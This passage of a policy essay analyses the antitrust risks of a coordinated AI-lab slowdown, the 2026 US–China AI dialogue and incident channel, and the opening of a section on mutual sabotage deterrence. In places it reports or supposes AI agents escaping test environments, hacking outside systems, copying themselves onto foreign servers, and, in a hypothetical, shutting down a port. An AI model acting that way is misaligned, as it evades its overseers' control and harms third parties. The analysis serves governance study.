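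Even the labs that agree to the limit would need someone to penalize violations. Outside evaluators can raise the chance of detection, *p*, but a critical report adds little to the penalty, *L*. The labs could punish one another, for example by refusing to share safety research or computing capacity with any that exceeded the limit. But competitors that agree to limit how fast they improve their products, and punish a rival for going faster, are close to forming the kind of cartel that antitrust law forbids.

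## Buist v. Anthropic: the antitrust case against a coordinated slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California, accusing them of forming a cartel. Six days earlier, the leaders of the four labs had endorsed a slower pace of AI development. The plaintiffs in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

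### The alleged agreement

The plaintiffs in Buist v. Anthropic rely entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, as Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Antitrust plaintiffs usually have to piece together a secret deal from emails or suspicious prices, but these plaintiffs say they need no leaked documents or confidential witnesses because the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

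The plaintiffs treat Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer and the replies from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis as acceptance. Amodei's suggestion that coordination would let labs slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage" helps their case. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), they also allege private dealings, saying that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for several weeks. Lehane did not name SpaceXAI, so the case against it seems to rest largely on Musk's post, "Dario is right".

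Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs cite this exchange as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. That inference seems weak for Amodei, since a careful company would also ask about the law before acting.

The plaintiffs claim an unusual harm, because nobody's subscription became more expensive. They argue that a subscription buys future improvements as well as today's model, so slower improvement at the same price is a hidden price rise, or "quality-adjusted overcharge". If a subscriber pays $20 a month for a service worth only $18 because of the slowdown, the overcharge is $24 a year. Successful antitrust plaintiffs recover three times their loss, so that subscriber would get $72, and ten million such subscribers would get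 $720 million.

The plaintiffs concede that the slowdown has not yet affected any product on sale, but they say it has already changed what the companies plan to invest and release. They want triple damages, an injunction to end the alleged agreement, and a jury trial.

By 3 October they had served all four companies, none of which had responded. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' a day later. The first case conference, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, is on 23 December. No ruling had been reported by early December.

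Each side can take some encouragement from a different suit by ChatGPT users, who accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. A federal judge in California refused to send the dispute to private arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

The labs also face the opposite complaint. On 12 November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI company to stop them developing advanced systems that could spread bioweapons and cyberattacks (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). An injunction would largely remove the antitrust problem for whatever the court ordered, because the companies would be obeying a judge rather than making a deal with their rivals.

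### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. They also require an agreement between separate businesses. A lab that slows down alone, as OpenAI did in September, does not break section 1, even if it hopes its rivals will follow.

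Competitors can make an illegal agreement without signing anything or speaking to one another. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors asking them to make rival cinemas charge higher prices. Each letter named all eight recipients, so each distributor knew the others had received the same request. They largely complied, and the Supreme Court held that joining a plan that plainly depended on everyone's cooperation was enough for a conspiracy.

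Amodei's essay was a similar invitation, and his rivals answered it publicly. But the distributors changed their terms, whereas the labs' leaders endorsed a direction and their companies still had not agreed on a limit by December. Altman committed OpenAI only to admitting outside evaluators, which does not slow development. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an agreement, beyond rivals acting alike, before they can demand a company's internal documents. The subscribers may struggle to say exactly what the labs agreed to do if they have only the public statements. The working group is a greater legal risk for the labs, because the plaintiffs will find out what it discussed if the case reaches discovery.

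The companies are also allowed to lobby together. The Supreme Court has held since the 1960s that competitors who jointly ask the government for a law do not violate the Sherman Act, even when the law would hurt their rivals. The plaintiffs accept this, and say they don't object to the companies seeking regulation or an antitrust exemption.

### Why safety is a difficult defence

Courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, meaning that the plaintiff does not have to prove harm and the defendants cannot justify the agreement. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are the standard examples. For most other agreements, courts use the "rule of reason", which has three steps. First, the plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The defendants must then show that it also helped competition, for example by making a new product possible.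 If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

The subscribers describe the slowdown as a restriction on output and quality, which points towards *per se* illegality. The labs would presumably reply that judges have little experience of AI safety agreements and should look at the effects before condemning one. Winning that argument might not help them much, because in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' defense that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

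The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethical rule that stopped its members from bidding against one another on price. When the government sued, the society argued that the rule protected the public, because price competition would lead engineers to submit deceptively low bids and then tempt them to do inferior, dangerous work. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (2021) discusses the case as a central precedent for AI companies.

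The society lost in 1978. The Court held that Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, and that the rule of reason does not let a defendant argue that competition itself is harmful. Anyone who thinks an industry would be safer without competition has to persuade Congress. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether cheap bids made buildings less safe.

The labs' argument for coordination closely resembles the engineers'. The labs invoke the prisoner's dilemma, in which competition makes even careful developers hurry, and an antitrust court would treat that as an argument that competition is bad. Proving their sincerity would not help the labs much either. The subscribers do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and under the engineers' precedent they do not need to.

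The precedent leaves some room for leniency. In an earlier case about lawyers' fees, the Court suggested that the public service aspect of a profession might justify treating some of its practices differently. It has since judged some professional rules more leniently than it would have in an ordinary business. But AI developers are not a licensed profession, and they would be asking for leniency over the central feature of their products. They would do better to argue that a safety rule improves competition, for example by giving customers information they could not get on their own, though this argument works only for some kinds of cooperation.

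### Three kinds of cooperation

**Sharing a vulnerability** carries the least antitrust risk. If one lab finds that a trick makes models help with bioweapons and warns the others, each lab remains free to decide what to build, when to release it and what to charge, so competition continues as before, with fewer dangerous products. American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to cause antitrust problems. The labs would have to share only information about the vulnerability. If their engineers also told one another when the next model was coming out, a plaintiff could argue that the warnings were a cover for coordinating releases.

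**Adopting a common test** is probably lawful if each lab decides for itself what to do about the result. Shared tests make products easier to compare, which helps competition. Congress encouraged joint research and standard-setting through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under the Act, courts must use the rule of reason for qualifying joint ventures, and companies that notify the government within 90 days of signing an agreement face only single damages. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, favours similar treatment for shared AI standards and safety testing. Lawfare, a law and national security publication, warns that the legal uncertainty grows when rivals need access to one another's unreleased models and private research.

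The risk is greater if the labs promise one another not to release any model that fails. An agreement among competitors not to sell something looks like a boycott, which is usually illegal *per se*. Companies can use even a sensible-looking safety standard against their competitors. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The proposal to approve it lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that this was not protected lobbying, because the association was a private body. A leading lab could likewise push for a test that its own models pass easily.

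**Agreeing on a maximum rate of progress** carries the most antitrust risk, because it restricts model improvement, the main way labs compete. OpenAI's proposed perplexity limit would be an agreement of this kind if the labs adopted it privately among themselves. Lawfare treats a coordinated pause as a hard case, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent even a verified pause.

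The US Justice Department has sued over a coordinated slowdown before. In 1969 it accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, partly by installing new devices only on dates they had all accepted. The companies settled without admitting guilt, so no court ruled on the claim. The labs would be delaying a hazard rather than a safety improvement, which is an important moral difference. But they could use that difference in court only by arguing that the public is better off with less competition.

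Enforcing the agreement would make the legal position worse. In the 1930s a guild of dress designers tried to stop other manufacturers copying its members' designs. It sent inspectors into shops, fined members who broke its rules and refused to supply retailers that sold copies. The Supreme Court held in 1941 that this was illegal, even if the copying was wrong, because private companies had taken on the job of judging and punishing violations. Labs that inspected one another and cut off a violator's access to safety research or computing capacity would be doing something similar. Antitrust law is therefore a bigger obstacle to the penalty, *L*, than to the agreement itself.

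It also makes an agreement less attractive to join. If *d* is what each lab expects to lose from litigation by agreeing to hold back, the payoff from joint restraint in the simple payoff table falls from 3 to 3 − *d*. That beats the 1 each gets from racing only when *d* is below 2. Even a lab that expects to win the case has to include the expense of lawyers and years of document requests in *d*. The International Center for Law & Economics points out that most of the damage from legal uncertainty is hard to see, because it consists of collaborations that companies narrow, postpone or never start.

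### Leave the law alone, or change it

The mildest response is to leave the law as it is. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption fits this view. Miller's argument seems right about warnings and tests, but is much harder to defend for a shared limit on the pace of development.

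In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Chamber published their answers without names or a count, so they show the range of expert opinion but are weaker evidence of how common each view is. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department reviews a company's plan and says whether it currently intends to sue. One expert thought the engineers' case arguably prevented officials from weighing safety against competition at all, but still preferred guidance to an exemption because guidance is easier to correct.

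A letter from the Justice Department would be quick and might be enough for a common test, but private plaintiffs like the subscribers in *Buist* could still sue. *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI instead asked Congress to clarify whether a coordinated slowdown would be illegal.

Only a statute could reliably protect a slowdown from private lawsuits. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would let them slow development together. Law360 reported the Trump administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable company. Hanley and Rao, who write from the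 anti-monopoly side of American politics, call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

Their suspicion is reasonable. The largest labs would probably write the rules and could choose tests that only a rich company can afford. They might also save billions on research if they knew nobody else was going faster.

The entrenchment argument is stronger against limits on the rate of progress, which Amodei called for in his essay, than against the capability thresholds that OpenAI proposed in November. Suppose the leading lab's models score 100 on a measure of capability and a smaller rival's score 80. If no lab may improve by more than 10 points a year, the rival stays 20 points behind for as long as the rule lasts. The rival can catch up if the rule instead bars every lab from going above 110 until safeguards improve.

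Congress could also reduce the danger by writing the exemption to open the agreement to every lab, require officials to attend the meetings, forbid any talk of prices or customers, and expire after a few years. The Defense Production Act already has a version of this. It lets the president sponsor a "voluntary agreement" among companies to meet a threat to national defence, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits if they follow its rules. The attorney general first has to find that no less anticompetitive agreement would do. The government used this power for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Whether AI risk qualifies is untested, and using the power for a slowdown would require a president who wanted one.

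A government mandate would avoid the need for an exemption. If a statute or regulator capped every lab's progress, labs would not have to agree to anything with competitors, and even those that refused to join a voluntary scheme would have to obey. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lack the incentive to protect the public. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, likewise objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements". A mandate is the cleanest legal solution, but it may be the hardest to get because, as Fortune notes, President Trump has rejected calls for regulation.

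| | Who is bound | Who checks | What happens to a lab that breaks the limit | What it leans on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No change in the law** | Labs that cooperate voluntarily | The labs' lawyers, then the courts | Little, since joint punishment is legally risky | Judges' tolerance of safety agreements |
| **Review letter** | Labs that follow the plan they submitted | Justice Department officials | Little | An administration that approves |
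| **Narrow exemption** | Labs that join | Whoever the statute names | Whatever penalties the statute lets labs impose | Congress and the president |
| **Mandate** | Every lab under the country's law | A regulator | Fines or other legal penalties | National law; a treaty to reach foreign labs |

### Europe, and limits set by treaty

A private pact would also have to comply with European competition law, since the labs sell in the EU. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty, which bans anticompetitive agreements, specifically mentions those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though the companies had not fixed prices. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

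EU law is more flexible in one respect. An agreement that restricts competition is lawful if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A common test could plausibly meet those conditions. A speed limit would be harder to justify as progress, though the labs could argue that progress includes safety. European customers who win damages recover only their actual loss, but the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

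A treaty could remove most of the antitrust problem in both the United States and the EU if national law set the limit itself. If Congress capped training runs by statute to fulfil a treaty with China, American labs that obeyed the cap would be following the law, and their customers would have no private agreement to challenge. EU competition law likewise does not punish companies for conduct that legislation requires. A treaty that only required governments to encourage industry agreements would protect the labs much less, because they would still have to choose the limit among themselves. Labs would also be exposed to antitrust claims if they privately agreed to go slower than a statute required.

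Chinese labs might also have a defence in American courts. American buyers once won a judgment of about $147 million against Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing export prices. An appeals court threw the case out in 2021 after concluding that Chinese law had required the companies to coordinate. A Chinese lab could make the same argument if a Chinese statute required it to slow down, but not if it had merely joined an American industry pact.

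## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel of 2026

A treaty could spare American labs most of their antitrust problems, but a limit that left out China would restrain only one side. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. They agreed to start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to the American side, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these agreements limits what a lab in either country may build.

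### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first American president to do so since 2017. The two leaders promised a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more positive and called the meeting a step towards a more pragmatic discussion of AI. However, Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a memo in which the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

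American and Chinese officials held one official meeting on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round followed. News of a new dialogue emerged on 21 July 2026, days after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. Chinese state media and commentators cited in Asia Times (2026) said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. That explanation flatters Beijing, and both governments had another reason to talk after OpenAI disclosed, also in July, that its models had hacked Hugging Face.

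Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. The officials discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), so the people who worked out the idea were mainly economic negotiators. Less than two weeks earlier, Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026).

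Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. He told Trump that the two countries could compete over AI but had more reason to cooperate, and should not simply guard against each other. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report on the visit (2026). But he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, ChinaTechNews reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

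### Two accounts of one agreement

Each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American wording, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese government's English version.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–U.S. AI Dialogue |
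| **Status** | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next exchange** | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| **Incident channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. The Chinese text, however, uses "AI" throughout. The mismatch is harmless as long as both governments mean AI in general. If an official took "super intelligence" to mean AI far more capable than the best humans, the channel would cover no incident so far.

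The Chinese description of the dialogue's status looks more accurate. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent was still describing the dialogue as something the two countries were establishing. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests the governments counted the September talks as the first.

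Most importantly, the two texts agree that the governments promised to create a channel but did not promise to use it. Neither government accepted a duty to report any particular kind of incident.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, later said more specifically that the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Misuse is probably the easiest place to start, because neither government wants AI to help terrorists with bioweapons, and sharing warnings about such threats need not slow either country's labs.

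The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel, because the victim of a serious AI incident might first mistake it for a military attack. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the working-level links looked like an effort to make stability more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The links themselves will need to become durable, because they now depend heavily on two presidents who get on well.

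### Shenzhen, and what comes next

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but did not define them. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest, though without going into what the word meant. Xi called for more contact and coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report (2026).

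Bessent's speech of 10 November gives the best indication of what the guardrails might contain. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. This would be useful, particularly if one side knows how to detect a danger that the other has missed. But it would be much weaker than a common standard, because each government could ignore what it learned.

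The day after the meeting, Bessent announced a more specific agreement, telling CNBC that both leaders thought humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully, and his words leave the scope uncertain. He first spoke of "any military decisions", and then said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing its route, while the second might cover only something like a missile strike on another country.

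Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers much more but is vaguer. An officer is "involved" in the decision whether they have twenty seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by software or spend an hour checking each target. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. Verification would be difficult because a satellite can photograph a missile launcher but cannot detect whether its software waits for human approval.

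Bessent presented the agreement as separate from the AI race. He is partly right, since both countries would lose from a war that a machine started by mistake. However, waiting for a human decision takes time, and a commander who believes the other side has stopped waiting will be tempted to do the same. The agreement would therefore be hardest to keep in a crisis, when it would also be most valuable.

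It is unclear whether the dialogue session promised for November took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still pending on 17 November, two days before the leaders met. No public report of a separate session had appeared by early December. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised session.

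Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in December, during the G20 summit at Trump's Doral golf club in Miami. The September texts commit them to little there. The Chinese list records only that each leader intends to attend the other's summit. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the whole relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan would be a natural place to define the guardrails, if the two governments want to.

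### What a crisis channel can do

Some people have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The two governments set up the original Washington–Moscow hotline, a teleprinter link, in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed them how slowly their messages travelled. It let each leader explain what was happening before the other guessed wrongly, but it did not limit any weapons.

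The simple payoff table for the AI race shows why this is valuable. In that table, racing gains a developer 1, and a racer who is caught loses *L* with probability *p*. Now suppose that a developer that is holding back may also be punished by mistake, with probability *f*, because its rival misreads an accident as an attack or as cheating. Against a restrained rival, restraint then yields 3 − *fL*, and racing still yields 4 − *pL*. Restraint is better only if

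(*p* − *f*)*L* > 1.

If *p* is 0.3 and *L* is 5, the result is 1.5 when the rival makes no mistakes, which is enough to deter racing. If the rival makes a mistake 15% of the time (*f* = 0.15), the result falls to 0.75 and deterrence fails, because good behaviour no longer offers enough protection. A channel that cuts mistakes to 5% raises the result to 1.25. The channel can lower *f* even if it never uncovers any cheating.

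The incident channel also gives warning. If a Chinese lab finds that its agent has copied itself onto foreign servers, an alert could let American companies disconnect those servers hours earlier.

A channel does little to prevent a deliberate race. A lab that is secretly training a forbidden model has no reason to report itself, so *p* hardly changes. Failing to call carries no penalty apart from the suspicion it creates. An alert may also be false, and the channel gives nobody the right to inspect a data centre to check it.

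Even these modest benefits depend on each side answering when the other calls. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone senior in Beijing. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* calls for a standing arrangement for this reason. It recommends learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. It argues that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. The maritime talks are an encouraging but fragile precedent. China cancelled them in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives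 visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

### An agent that crosses a border

Suppose an American lab is training an agent to find software flaws. The agent escapes its test environment, breaks into the computers of a large Chinese port and shuts down the cranes. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to servers in the United States. They do not know whether the American government attacked the port or a company lost control of a model.

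Before hearing anything, they might put the chance of a deliberate attack at 60%. They might also expect the United States to claim an accident 90% of the time if there really was one, and 50% of the time if it was covering up an attack. A convincing technical record would be harder to fake, so suppose that Washington could produce one 90% of the time after an accident but only 10% of the time after an attack. Bayes' rule gives these results:

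| What Beijing receives | Estimated chance of a deliberate attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% |
| A message claiming an accident | 45% |
| A message with a convincing technical record | 14% |
| Silence after a message should have arrived | 88% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a phone call without evidence achieves much less than one with it. Halting the agent would limit the damage but prove little, since a deliberate attacker could also halt it. Records showing that the agent had also attacked American companies might be better evidence, and Chinese investigators could check them with the victims.

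The last row is more worrying. Once a channel exists, silence looks suspicious, but Washington might be silent only because the lab had not yet noticed the escape or told anyone. California's SB 53 might give the lab 15 days to report the escape, or not require a report at all, and any report would go to a state office. The port's owners would want an answer within hours. A channel between governments therefore depends on labs reporting promptly and on national law requiring them to.

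Washington would also have to decide how much to reveal. To secure the port, Chinese engineers would need to know which software flaws the agent had used, which passwords it had stolen and where copies of it might still be running. The same information would show China how an advanced American model hacks.

If the agent were Chinese and the victim American, the Chinese government and the lab that trained the model might not know the agent existed, because Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models and a criminal in a third country could build an agent from one. According to EconoTimes's paraphrase, Bessent has said that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving "its models", but nobody has explained whether a downloaded copy still counts as China's model.

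Berkowitz and EconoTimes both found the public statements unclear about what would set off an alert and what it should contain. Several practical questions need answers before the channel could handle the port case:

- How much damage makes an incident serious enough to report, and does an escape count if the lab stops it before it does any harm?
- Must a government report a dangerous discovery, such as the weaknesses in internet cryptography that American labs told Washington about, or only an accident?
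- How soon must it call, and does the clock start when the lab finds out or when the government does?
- Who answers at night, and can that person understand a technical report?
- May the recipient pass the warning to its own companies or its hackers?
- What happens after the first alert if the two sides disagree about the cause?

Officials could settle most of these questions without agreeing on anything about the AGI race. They would need a short protocol and some practice, such as a yearly exercise with a simulated incident. The last two are harder because they require each side to trust the other with militarily valuable information.

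### Chips and the wider rivalry

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the restrictions again just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm gestures between the leaders, including a brief hug, but no settlement of the dispute over chips.

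In principle, chips are among the strongest incentives Washington could offer. In the payoff table, a detected cheater loses 3 when its rival returns to racing. Suppose that access to American chips is worth another 2 to China, and that Washington supplies them only while China keeps an agreement. China would then lose 5 if it were caught cheating, so the chance of detection would need to exceed only one in five, rather than one in three, to deter cheating.

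But Washington gains this leverage only if it is willing to sell the chips when China behaves well. If it withholds them regardless, China loses nothing extra by cheating. Selling them is also risky, because China could use the same chips to race if the agreement collapsed. The leverage may also shrink over time. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expect further restrictions to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, after which American permission would matter less.

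China has its own leverage through rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need. It restricted their export in 2025 in response to American tariffs. In theory, each country could promise secure supplies as long as the other respected a limit on AI. The negotiators have instead kept chips out of the AI talks. This probably made the September agreement easier to reach, but it also left the agreement without an obvious reward or penalty.

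The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules for AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" international bodies' efforts to assert centralised control of AI. The American vote against the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI fits that policy. Wang Yi said in October 2026 that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A bilateral incident channel suits both positions, since Washington can treat it as a practical arrangement between two powers while Beijing treats it as a first step towards broader rules.

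China's enthusiasm for rules doesn't prove that it would accept a strict one. A country that is behind in AI loses little by asking the leading country to be careful, and it gains time if that country slows down. China's position would be more convincing if it made a substantial concession, such as letting foreign experts test an unreleased Chinese model.

An essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, gives somewhat better evidence of concern. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published in November 2026, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal's main audience is party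 officials, so the essay was probably not written just to impress foreigners.

If Chinese leaders believe the warning, the race looks more like a trust dilemma. But the warning appears in an essay, not a policy, and the United States cannot safely assume that Xi agrees with all of it. American leaders have sent less consistent signals. Trump spoke to Xi about the future of humanity in September, yet he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten it, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). That record would give Chinese officials little reassurance that Washington would restrain itself.

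| | Who is bound | Who checks | What happens to a violator | What it leans on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI dialogue** | Two governments, which promised to meet | Nobody | Nothing | The presidents' relationship |
| **Incident channel** | Two governments, which promised to set it up | Each government reports on its own side | Suspicion | Fast reporting by labs, and laws that require it |
| **Military understanding** | Two governments, according to Bessent | Nobody, though spies may see something | No stated penalty | Shared fear of accidental war |
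| **American chip controls** | Companies under American law | American officials | Fines or prosecution | America's lead in chips |

### Does agreement have to wait for a crisis?

In March 2026 Chatham House, a London policy institute, argued that international AI governance was deadlocked and that substantive progress would probably come only after a crisis. Six months later the United States and China had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel without a crisis forcing them to.

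Whether this counts against the argument depends on what "substantive" means. A substantive rule would presumably make a lab or an army do something it otherwise wouldn't. The dialogue and the channel don't meet that test. The military understanding might, if either side changed its weapons or orders because of it, but there is no public sign of that yet. Governments that were worried about AI but unwilling to limit themselves would probably agree to this kind of thing, because talking restricts them very little. The agreements therefore refute only the stronger claim that Washington and Beijing could agree on nothing in advance.

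The timing gives Chatham House some support. The September agreement came after Claude Mythos alarmed governments in the spring, American models escaped their test environments in the summer, and the leading labs publicly called for a slowdown. If these small scares helped produce a limited agreement, a more serious incident might lead to a broader one.

A crisis could also make agreement harder. In the port example, a Chinese government that concluded it had been attacked would be more likely to speed up its own military AI than to propose a treaty. The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites ended inspections there. And if the crisis were a loss of control over a very capable system, governments might have no chance to negotiate afterwards. Chatham House may well be right that governments will wait for a crisis, but that would still be a bad plan.

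Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis occurs. This is compatible with Chatham House's prediction. Even after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme, stronger inspection rules took six years to adopt. If American and Chinese officials had already agreed on what counts as an incident, how to exchange evidence and which tests they both trusted, they might need only weeks after a shock to turn that work into binding limits.

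A burdensome commitment made before any such shock would be a clear counterexample to the Chatham House argument. For example, the two governments could require their labs to report escaped agents within 24 hours and agree to share those reports with each other. This would still not slow the race, but it would force companies in both countries to disclose incidents they would rather keep private.

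## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: restraint through the threat of sabotage

None of the agreements that Trump and Xi reached in 2026 penalises a violator. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had proposed a penalty that needs no agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argued that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every state expects this, none should try. They named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which either superpower could still have destroyed the other after suffering a first strike.

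In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that MAIM would become "the default regime" as governments realised what was at stake. They also recommend it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplied training data to AI labs. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, criticises the paper for blurring the prediction and the recommendation. The prediction could be right even if the recommendation is wrong, since states might sabotage one another's projects without making anyone safer.

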